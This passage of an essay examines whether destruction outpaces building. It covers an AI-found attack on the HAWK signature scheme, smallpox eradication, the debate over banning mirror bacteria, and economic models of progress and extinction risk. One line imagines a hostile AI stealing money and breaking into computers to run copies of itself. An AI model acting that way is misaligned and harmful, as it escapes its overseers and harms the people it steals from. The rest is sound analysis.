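They call these ratings speculative and didn't derive them from a model or data. The rating for biology is the easiest to justify in general terms. A software company can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and then people have to be persuaded to take it. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay added that people would hardly accept hundreds of vaccines if there were hundreds of new diseases. AI could help with early detection and faster vaccine design, and some people want governments to speed up such defences.

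Barten and Martin mainly argue that strong defences in most fields may not be enough. If winning in one field would let an attacker take over completely, good defences in the others would not prevent that. If there are five such fields and defenders have an independent 90% chance of holding each one, they have only a 59% chance of holding all five. The same arithmetic applies to Manheim's system that needs every component.

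Layers of defence favour the defender. If an attacker has to get past five independent layers, and each stops 90% of attacks, only one attack in 100,000 succeeds. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether success in a single field can decide the whole outcome. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers, for example, still has to move the money, hide it and avoid arrest, and each of those steps gives defenders another chance.

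Barten and Martin also note that an AI used for defence has to obey the law, while a hostile one can steal money or break into computers to run copies of itself. But the defenders can openly ask for money, staff and help from the authorities.

### An attack on HAWK

In July 2026 an AI model ended the candidacy of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers first presented in 2022. A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website and not a copy. Future quantum computers could forge most signatures in use today, so the US standards agency NIST has been running a public competition for replacements. HAWK was fast and its signatures were small, and in May 2026 it was one of nine schemes to reach the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026).

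HAWK's secret key is hidden in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To find it, an attacker has to solve a geometric problem that gets exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in this lattice that nobody had exploited. The symmetry roughly halves the number of dimensions an attacker faces.

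Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to find, develop and check the attack. The person working with Claude was not a specialist in lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the project. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

The attack weakened HAWK but did not make it worthless. It cut the number of steps needed to break a small version, which the designers had provided as a target, from an estimated 2^64 to 2^38, and Anthropic's program could recover that version's key in under four hours on a 96-core server. For the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the number fell from 2^150 to 2^108. That version is now about four trillion times easier to break, but breaking it is still impossible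 in practice. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

The speed asymmetry between sixty hours and two years looks less striking if we also count the work that led up to the attack. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved in *HAWK* that knowing such a symmetry would halve the scheme's security in bits. Claude found the symmetry they lacked. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

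AI had also helped to defend HAWK shortly before. In June, four cryptographers published what looked like a far more serious attack, which depended on several unproven assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing it over two days with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A crucial step succeeded in only 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK, and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large. He traced the failure to one of the assumptions. Without AI, people might have worried for much longer about an attack that didn't work.

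### Destruction or part of building?

HAWK's designers lost a candidate they had worked on for years, but no user lost anything, because nobody had deployed it. NIST holds the competition to find such weaknesses. An earlier candidate, SIKE, also failed late in the process, when researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. NIST is building standards that people can trust, and rejecting weak schemes is part of that work, much as selection improves a population by removing harmful mutations. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still lists the other eight candidates.

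Much of what went into HAWK has also survived. The attack applies only to HAWK's design, not to lattice cryptography in general. Ducas says his team pushed the design one step too far for efficiency, and can now take more time to understand the ideas behind it.

If Claude had found the same flaw ten years after banks and governments had adopted HAWK, it would be much more reasonable to call the discovery destructive, because people would be relying on the scheme and replacing it would take years. Something like this may already be happening to older encryption. In December 2026, US officials said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

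The remedy is to switch to newer encryption. About 70% of internet traffic in Britain already has this protection, according to Smout, in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, but the government's timetable for moving everything runs until 2035. The switch will come too late to protect messages that somebody has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that spies are now collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

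It also matters who finds a flaw first. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers before publishing the attack, and they helped check the result. A criminal gang with access to an equally capable model could also have afforded the $100,000, and would have had no reason to tell anyone.

Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. The full version of AES, which has three more rounds of scrambling, remains unbroken after 25 years of attempts. Saarinen expects AI to improve security overall, since it can only find bugs that already exist. This matches the optimistic outcome in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, provided that people can fix flaws faster than they create them.

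### The eradication of smallpox

Unlike the things on Gould's list, smallpox was harmful, and people worked hard to destroy it. It killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the last natural infection came 181 years later, in Somalia. The final campaign, which the World Health Organization stepped up in 1967, took ten years, cost about $300 million and needed tens of thousands of health workers.

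Smallpox took 181 years to eradicate, which is quick compared with the thousands of years over which the virus evolved, so speed asymmetry holds here in a sense. But eradication was far from easy, because the virus made new copies of itself in every patient and any district that the vaccinators missed could reinfect the others. Suppose there are ten million cases and vaccination reduces the average number of people each patient infects to one half. After about 23 rounds of infection, one case is left. If vaccination then stops and each patient again infects two people, cases return to ten million in only another 23 rounds.

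The campaign succeeded partly because smallpox had unusual weaknesses. It had no animal hosts, its rash made patients easy to identify, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. A similar campaign against polio began in 1988 but missed its target of finishing by 2000, partly because most people infected with polio have no symptoms. The smallpox virus still survives in samples kept by two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

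### Complexity, copies and defences

How easily a species can be wiped out depends on more than its complexity. The moa bred slowly, lived only in New Zealand and had no experience of human hunters, and some 2,000 settlers wiped it out without planning to. The smallpox virus is far simpler, yet eradicating it took a worldwide campaign. Rats are about as complex as moa, but they breed quickly, live almost everywhere and avoid danger well, and New Zealanders find them extremely hard to get rid of. In 2001, helicopters dropped about 120 tonnes of poisoned bait to clear rats from a single uninhabited island.

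The number of copies and the quality of the defences therefore seem to matter more than complexity. The same is true of Sophocles' plays, since the seven that survive are no simpler than the lost ones.

Copies are much less useful if they all share a weakness. Most bananas sold in Europe and America in the early twentieth century were Gros Michel, a variety that growers propagated from cuttings, so the plants were genetically almost identical. A soil fungus that could kill one could kill them all, and by the 1960s growers had largely abandoned the variety. Similarly, if a billion phones use the same encryption scheme, theft or fire would affect only a few of them, but one mathematical discovery could weaken the encryption on all of them at once.

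Complexity does help attackers in one way, by giving them more places to look. In the software example, eight units of effort on each side left the attacker with 1.6 zero days out of ten flaws. If the program grows to have twenty flaws and each side's effort stays the same, the attacker can expect 4.8.

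## Mirror bacteria: a technology held back in advance

Like the Gros Michel bananas, all known life shares a trait that could become a weakness. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. Viruses, predators and immune systems recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of such molecules, so they might not recognise an organism built from the mirror-image forms.

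A mirror bacterium would be a cell with all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every kind of molecule at once. A mirror bacterium with food it could use would live much as its ordinary counterpart does.

Biologists wanted mirror cells because such cells would interact little with the rest of life. Medicines made of mirror molecules can last longer in the body because our enzymes don't easily break them down, and mirror cells might manufacture them without risk of infection by ordinary viruses. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis hoped mirror life would be safe to experiment with because it would not affect other organisms.

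In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to design and build mirror cells (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). The same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity risks, including those of mirror life (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

### The 2024 warning

Five years later, some of the people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria argued that nobody should. Thirty-eight scientists, including Church and two Nobel laureates, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They were worried about the same property that had made mirror cells attractive.

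Bacteria often enter the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut and lungs. Healthy people rarely notice, because their immune systems clear the bacteria, partly by cutting up bacterial proteins and displaying the pieces to cells that organise the immune response. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore need no special ability to cause disease, because it could keep growing unchecked, perhaps in a very wide range of animals and plants. That growth would probably harm the host and might kill it.

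Outside the body, mirror bacteria would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. But they would have less food, because they couldn't use many of the nutrients that other life produces. The scientists thought fewer deaths might make up for this in some environments.

Adamala and colleagues doubted that anybody could undo a release. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some places, but people couldn't use them to protect every river, field and wild animal, and the bacteria would keep evolving. Even viruses designed to attack mirror bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the largest harms, according to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief. Smallpox infected only humans, and eradicating it still took a worldwide campaign, whereas mirror bacteria might live in soil,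 water and many species.

The scientists were much less sure that all this would happen. They said they could not rule out the worst case, in which lethal infections spread through a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* goes further on one point, calling it "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked by natural controls. But Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times.

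More research can only partly reduce this uncertainty. Biologists can safely test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but the direct test of whether a mirror bacterium would spread is to make one and release it. The British government's Office for Science encountered this problem at an expert meeting in January 2025. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes a note from the meeting saying that many of the risks of mirror life will remain poorly understood "unless it comes into being".

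### Weighing a small gain against a permanent loss

Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror cells, so the benefit of building the cells is only some scientific knowledge and whatever they would save in making mirror medicines. Suppose they saved $1 billion a year for fifty years, or $50 billion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. If an accident would cost just one year of that output, the expected loss would exceed the saving at any probability above 1 in 2,000. Adamala and colleagues fear an accident far worse than that.

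Calculations like this could rule out almost any experiment, because anybody can imagine a tiny chance that it ends in disaster. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall come close to this kind of reasoning in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*. They ask whether risky research meets a serious need, whether suitable experts have weighed it, and whether people can minimise its risks. They conclude that making mirror organisms fails this test, partly because "even the remotest possibility" of an existential accident must be taken seriously. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, agrees about mirror life but argues that the same test would rule out dangerous-virus experiments that Imperiale and Casadevall have defended.

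The case against building mirror bacteria doesn't depend on such a sweeping principle. Specialists have described how the bacteria would cause harm, experiments support parts of their account, and people would lose very little by not building them.

Governments would lose little by deciding early. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of ten to fifty years. Governments that ban mirror bacteria now can lift the ban if new evidence shows them to be harmless, perhaps before anybody could have built one anyway, but if they allow the work and the evidence shows danger, a ban may come too late.

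The argument for holding back mirror bacteria rests on irreversibility. Speed asymmetry plays only a small part, since someone would first have to spend years and a great deal of money building the bacteria, and a loss that took a century to spread would be just as permanent. Random-change asymmetry matters even less, because the scientists predict harm from one particular property of the cells, not from change in general. The argument does not depend on value fragility.

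### From a warning to a funding ban

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent mirror life, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Scientists met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September to discuss the risks. That month, Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in *Science*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules (The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*).

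The US National Academies were more cautious. They held a workshop in September 2025 and published *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of what the participants said. It lists open technical questions, such as how to detect mirror cells, and distinguishes research on mirror molecules from research on cells that can reproduce.

These responses are less independent than they look. The scientists behind the warning set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organised several of the meetings and asked the National Academies to hold theirs. Open Philanthropy supported both the original report and the fund. But the scientists also asked their colleagues to look for mistakes. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists, told Noema that finding an error "would have been great for the world".

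The strongest rule so far is a White House policy, published in July 2026, that bars federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research, including the creation of mirror life. Researchers who break it can lose their federal money and be denied new life-science grants for five years, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The policy doesn't cover privately funded research, and extending it to that would take a new law from Congress. According to the same report, no government has yet passed a law against creating mirror life.

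### Would they really spread?

Some scientists think that the danger is overstated or that bans are premature. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues supported the first view in *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026). They concluded from mathematical models that a shortage of usable nutrients and competition from established microbes would severely limit mirror life across a broad range of conditions.

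Six scientists, most of whom had signed the original warning, replied that this conclusion depends on what kills bacteria in the models. Suppose that the ordinary bacteria in a pond reproduce just fast enough to replace those that die. Mirror bacteria reproduce more slowly by a fraction s, but avoid a fraction q of the deaths. Their numbers will grow if

1 − s > 1 − q, or more simply s < q.

If viruses and predators cause 60% of bacterial deaths and mirror bacteria escape both, mirror bacteria can spread even while reproducing at half the normal rate. In a model where every cause of death affects both kinds of bacteria equally, mirror bacteria have no such advantage, and even a slight handicap keeps them out.

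In *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) point out that several of the main models make this second assumption. Pla-Mauri and colleagues found that mirror bacteria could invade when they added a predator that ate only ordinary bacteria, but they treated this as a special case that applies mainly to degraded ecosystems or unusually powerful predators. Agashe and colleagues reply that viruses, predators and immune defences are often the main causes of death for bacteria in surface water, active soil and animal tissue. They add that infected animals could keep bringing mirror bacteria into places where the bacteria can't sustain themselves.

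The two sides also disagree about why nobody has found life with a different chemistry on Earth. Pla-Mauri and colleagues take its absence as a sign that it couldn't survive alongside ordinary life. Agashe and colleagues think it more likely that evolution had no way to produce mirror life.

The reply argues convincingly that the models offer little reassurance about places where viruses and predators kill most bacteria. It doesn't show that mirror bacteria would spread, because nobody knows how large s would be for a cell that doesn't exist. Spreading also wouldn't by itself make them deadly. Some chemists have argued that the immune system might recognise mirror versions of certain sugars, which would weaken the medical case for the warning.

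### Where to stop

John Glass, a biologist who worked towards mirror cells before signing the warning, says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). People agree much less about how early research towards a mirror cell should stop.

Adamala and colleagues want to stop research that aims at mirror bacteria, and the production of a few components that would bring researchers close to making a complete cell. They recommend no new limits on making mirror molecules for other purposes. More than twenty approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, including etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients. But the techniques used to make mirror molecules for other purposes can also be used in work toward mirror bacteria, and RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes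 that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to watch.

In the Straits Times article, organisers of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore suggest that scrutiny should increase as research combines more of the capabilities needed to make mirror bacteria, instead of starting at a single threshold. Others would prefer rules for all synthetic cells, whatever their handedness. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticises the debate so far for focusing mostly on the dangers.

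Critics have some reason to fear that rules will restrict useful research. The American policy extends earlier restrictions under which officials paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies. None of the projects involved mirror life, but the pauses show how much work a vaguely worded rule against dangerous research can affect. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the new policy could turn out too loose or too strict. A narrow rule against making mirror cells that can reproduce would avoid much of this problem, but it would also give less warning if somebody were close to making them.

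### Those who don't comply

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) consider who might create mirror life despite a ban in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the research organisation RAND: people who reject the warnings, people who think they can control the risks, and people who imagine that mirror life could be a usable weapon. They argue that rules have to come before the first mirror organism, because there may be no reliable warning signs and containment may be impossible afterwards. They also want the United States to work with China from the start, since an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

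Restraint by law-abiding scientists helps even if others ignore it. The first team to make mirror bacteria would show that it can be done and give others methods to copy. If the best-equipped laboratories stay out, anybody who goes ahead must solve the hard problems and fund the work alone. A government that wanted a weapon would also have to consider that mirror bacteria might kill its own people and crops. That risk wouldn't deter somebody who didn't care about surviving, which is why Adamala and colleagues want any attempt to be slow, expensive and scientifically difficult.

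### What made restraint easier

A reader's comment on the online essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains much of why mirror bacteria have been easier to hold back than other technologies. Countries keep burning fossil fuels because they are so hard to replace, keep nuclear weapons for the power they give, and keep improving AI because it is useful now. Nobody has a comparably strong reason to build mirror bacteria. No company depends on selling them, and the medicines they were supposed to produce can be made chemically.

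There were also few potential builders, so a few dozen people could include much of the relevant expertise. Several of the leading potential builders studied the risks, changed their minds and signed the warning. They gave up a long-term ambition, but no existing product or customers. It would be much harder to persuade thousands of competing companies to give up something that already made money.

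Their restraint has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2025 or 2026. That may change sooner than the original estimates suggest. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a simple synthetic cell, with ordinary handedness, that could grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria. If the work becomes cheap enough for a small laboratory, a few dozen scientists will no longer be able to prevent it by agreeing among themselves.

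## Speeding up all progress at once

We would give up far more by holding back all progress than by holding back mirror bacteria. Progress has made people's lives longer, freer and richer, which is the usual reason for wanting more of it sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this reasoning leaves out how humanity ends.

Ord draws quality of life as a curve that mostly rises over time. If a burst of progress puts everything, including science, the economy, laws and moral attitudes, permanently a year ahead of schedule, the whole curve shifts a year to the left. Because the curve mostly rises, people are better off at nearly every date than they would have been.

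But the curve has to end at some point. The end may come on a date people can't change, for example when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits. Or progress may bring the end closer, which Ord calls an endogenous end time. If somebody is bound to invent a weapon so cheap and destructive that humanity dies out soon afterwards, advancing progress by a year brings both the weapon and the extinction forward by a year.

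Suppose humanity has five years left, and quality of life is 10 this year and rises by 2 every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 70 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| A year ahead, end a year earlier | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | – | 60 |

Either way, humanity skips the year worth 10. If the end date is fixed, it gets a year worth 20 in its place, a net gain of 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, it gets no replacement and loses 10.

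The second case is a loss whatever the shape of the curve, because the new curve is just the old one with the first year cut off. If q(t) is quality of life, T is the number of years left and humanity jumps ahead by a years, the total changes by

−∫₀ᵃ q(t) dt

which is minus the value of the skipped years. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. A permanent doubling of the pace would cost more than a single jump. Humanity would pass through the same five levels in half the time, for a total of 35.

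This result depends on adding up value over time and giving earlier and later years equal weight. Ord defends both assumptions in a longer work, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Someone who cared only about the average quality of the years people actually live would prefer the third row of the table to the first, since its four years average 15 and the original five average 14. The result also assumes that the skipped year is good on balance. Someone who thinks factory farming makes the present bad on balance should prefer to skip the year.

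Ord thinks economists have missed the problem partly because they often assume in their models that progress continues forever, so there is always more progress to bring forward. Many also count future benefits for less simply because they come later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss 500 years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as the same loss today. Discounting can make faster progress look good even if it shortens the future, but Ord points out that the case for it would then rest on impatience.

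### What if nobody knows which ending it will be?

If the end date has a probability p of being fixed, a one-year advance changes the expected total by

p × (quality of the extra final year) − (quality of the skipped year)

In the table, the extra year is twice as good as the skipped one, so advancing progress is worthwhile if p is above 50%. If the final year is ten times as good as the present, as in Ord's example, 10% is enough. He considers this a promising way to rescue the case for advancing progress.

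*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, develops a similar argument. A civilisation that lasts until something outside its control ends it has probably spread widely, governed itself well and had a long time to improve. Futures that end this way should therefore be better than futures in which people destroy themselves, which is a reason to speed up progress. But the reply also includes a case in which self-destruction is fifteen times as likely as an end outside people's control, and the futures without self-destruction are only ten times as valuable. If we apply that tenfold difference to the final year, speeding up progress gains 10/16 of a present year in expectation and loses a whole one, so it does more harm than good.

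Ord concludes that the historical benefits of progress can't settle whether speeding it up is good. The last two rows of the table are identical for four years, so somebody living in year 4 couldn't tell from past quality of life which row they were in. Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely or claim that stagnation would be better, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

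### Where the asymmetry comes in

Gould's asymmetry matters in this model only if progress brings the end closer. Suppose a war halves the quality of year 3, from 14 to 7, and people then recover completely. Advancing progress by a year also brings the war forward, but it still replaces a year at 10 with either a year at 20, if the end date stays fixed, or nothing, if the end comes a year sooner. The gain or loss is the same as without the war. The fact that destruction is faster than building therefore affects the answer to Ord's question only if the damage is irreversible.

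If science keeps making destruction easier relative to building, as Gould thought it does, some future invention could make human extinction easy to cause, and humanity could plausibly end through its own actions. Ord estimates from the fossil record that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so if humanity dies out in the next few centuries, people will probably have caused it.

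None of this proves that faster progress brings catastrophe closer. How easily something breaks is a poor guide to whether anyone will break it. Most shop windows stay intact although they are easy to smash, and New Zealand is trying to eradicate its rats although they are hard to wipe out. Progress also improves defences, and faster progress could help people get through a dangerous period sooner.

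### Getting through a dangerous period

Ord's deadly weapon is an example of *transition risk*, which comes from taking a step. Someone crossing a minefield faces this kind of risk, and running doesn't reduce it because the number of steps stays the same. *State risk* comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, like standing in a busy road, and moving faster reduces it.

For example, suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every year for the next fifty years and is then safe. Its chance of surviving is 60.5%. If it jumps ahead by a year, it faces only 49 dangerous years and the chance rises to 61.1%. If the safe period is worth a million years like this one, the increase is worth about 6,000 such years. In Ord's model, even a slight effect on the risk of extinction matters much more than the skipped year when the future is long.

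The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner develop this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk X is the sum of the yearly risks, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Since A keeps rising, they can add up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at which technology passes level A) dA

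Faster progress reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe at each moment added up over all time. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain, so a temporary burst of speed does not lower the chance of long-term survival.

Halting progress is eventually fatal in this model, because the risk never goes away. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. Reversing progress wouldn't help much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924, when the yearly risk may have been far lower, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

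### Why richer societies might be safer

The argument so far assumes that the danger eventually fades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to fade because people will get richer. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, as a family's second car adds less than its first, while their lives become more worth protecting. They should therefore be willing to give up more for safety.

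In their second model, a society consumes a share x of what its technology allows and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. Technology makes the world more dangerous, but caution makes it safer, and β is larger than α. A society can therefore reduce risk without becoming poorer if it puts all its new wealth into safety. A poor society chooses to accept the growing danger. Once it is rich enough, it starts to sacrifice consumption, and risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and a similar pattern may apply to pollution.

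The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, while if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Long-term survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people always value extra consumption too much to reduce risk fast enough.

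Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ at 1.5 and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, which gives a chance of survival of about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology makes the next year 22% more dangerous than it would have been, but it raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points because humanity skips ten risky years. People living through such a leap could easily think it had lowered humanity's chance of survival.

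Transition risk makes the answer less clear. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, each stage is twice as dangerous per year but lasts half as long, so the total risk stays the same. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, perhaps because hurried laboratories skip checks, speed is harmful. A good policy response can help, especially if one safety measure covers many risks. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, protects against accidents at ten laboratories as well as at one, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In the model, this response makes speed safer only once society has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, which is about 25 years away in the illustration.

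### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes instead that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year people use it. They can avoid any further risk by switching it off.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so they should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should switch it off immediately. Jones chose both risks for illustration, but they show that a small change in risk can reverse the decision.

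As people get richer, they value their lives more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits:

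| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption is worth only a small risk, because consumption can do only a limited amount of good. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because the gain and the potential loss are then both years of life.

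Giving the future more weight can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves lifespans unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The second result should make people suspicious of the model, which treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse. Jones acknowledges this, and that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

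Jones disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions. Jones asks how far to go when stopping is safe, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast to go when standing still is dangerous. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) argues that if any risky technology already exists, the pace of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The safest pace therefore depends largely on whether the danger comes mainly from existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, or from ones not yet built.

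It also depends on whether richer societies will spend more on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people care nothing about future generations. For the United States, that would be more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

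Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires policy to improve eventually, though it need not be right today. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier draft doubted that wealth would be enough. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and a rich country can fear that as much as a poor one. If so, growth would pay for more weapons as well as more safety, and only an agreement between rivals would reduce the danger.

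### When technology gets ahead of institutions

Both Ord's model and the main results of Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that everything relevant speeds up together, or that policy responds well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how much can change without that assumption. Suppose danger grows in proportion to technology, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and reduce that danger by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, with the same safety measures, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

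MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and think this could happen soon. People would still think, talk and learn at their old speed, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. Faster technology would then have much the same effect as slower people and institutions, whereas speeding up every part of history equally would only make the same events happen sooner.

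To illustrate this, they imagine that the technological changes from 1925 to 2025 arrived over the same hundred years, but that everybody was awake for only 100 minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have had far less time to understand nuclear weapons or the internet before deciding what to do about them.

They also imagine squeezing the century into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

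Some delays are easier to remove than others. The American drug regulator must announce meetings of its advisers at least fifteen days ahead, and the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, fifteen days would matter as much as five months do now. Officials could change the notice rule, but they couldn't make people think ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, though not enough to remove the problem. They argue that people should prepare for faster progress, not that it would be worse overall.

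Some technologies would also speed up more than others. AI could advance mathematics and computer science quickly because much of that work needs only reasoning and simulation, whereas drug development depends on slow experiments. A new way to break into computers might therefore arrive long before a new vaccine, even if work on both began on the same day.

Uneven progress can also make the world safer if protection advances faster than danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. Slowing down adds months of danger from existing models and leaves the danger of each new step unchanged. Delay alone therefore increases the risk, and it helps only if safety research produces enough protection in the extra time.

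In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if a company develops its models at full speed. It falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the original pace, with any delay limited to a year. These figures are a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

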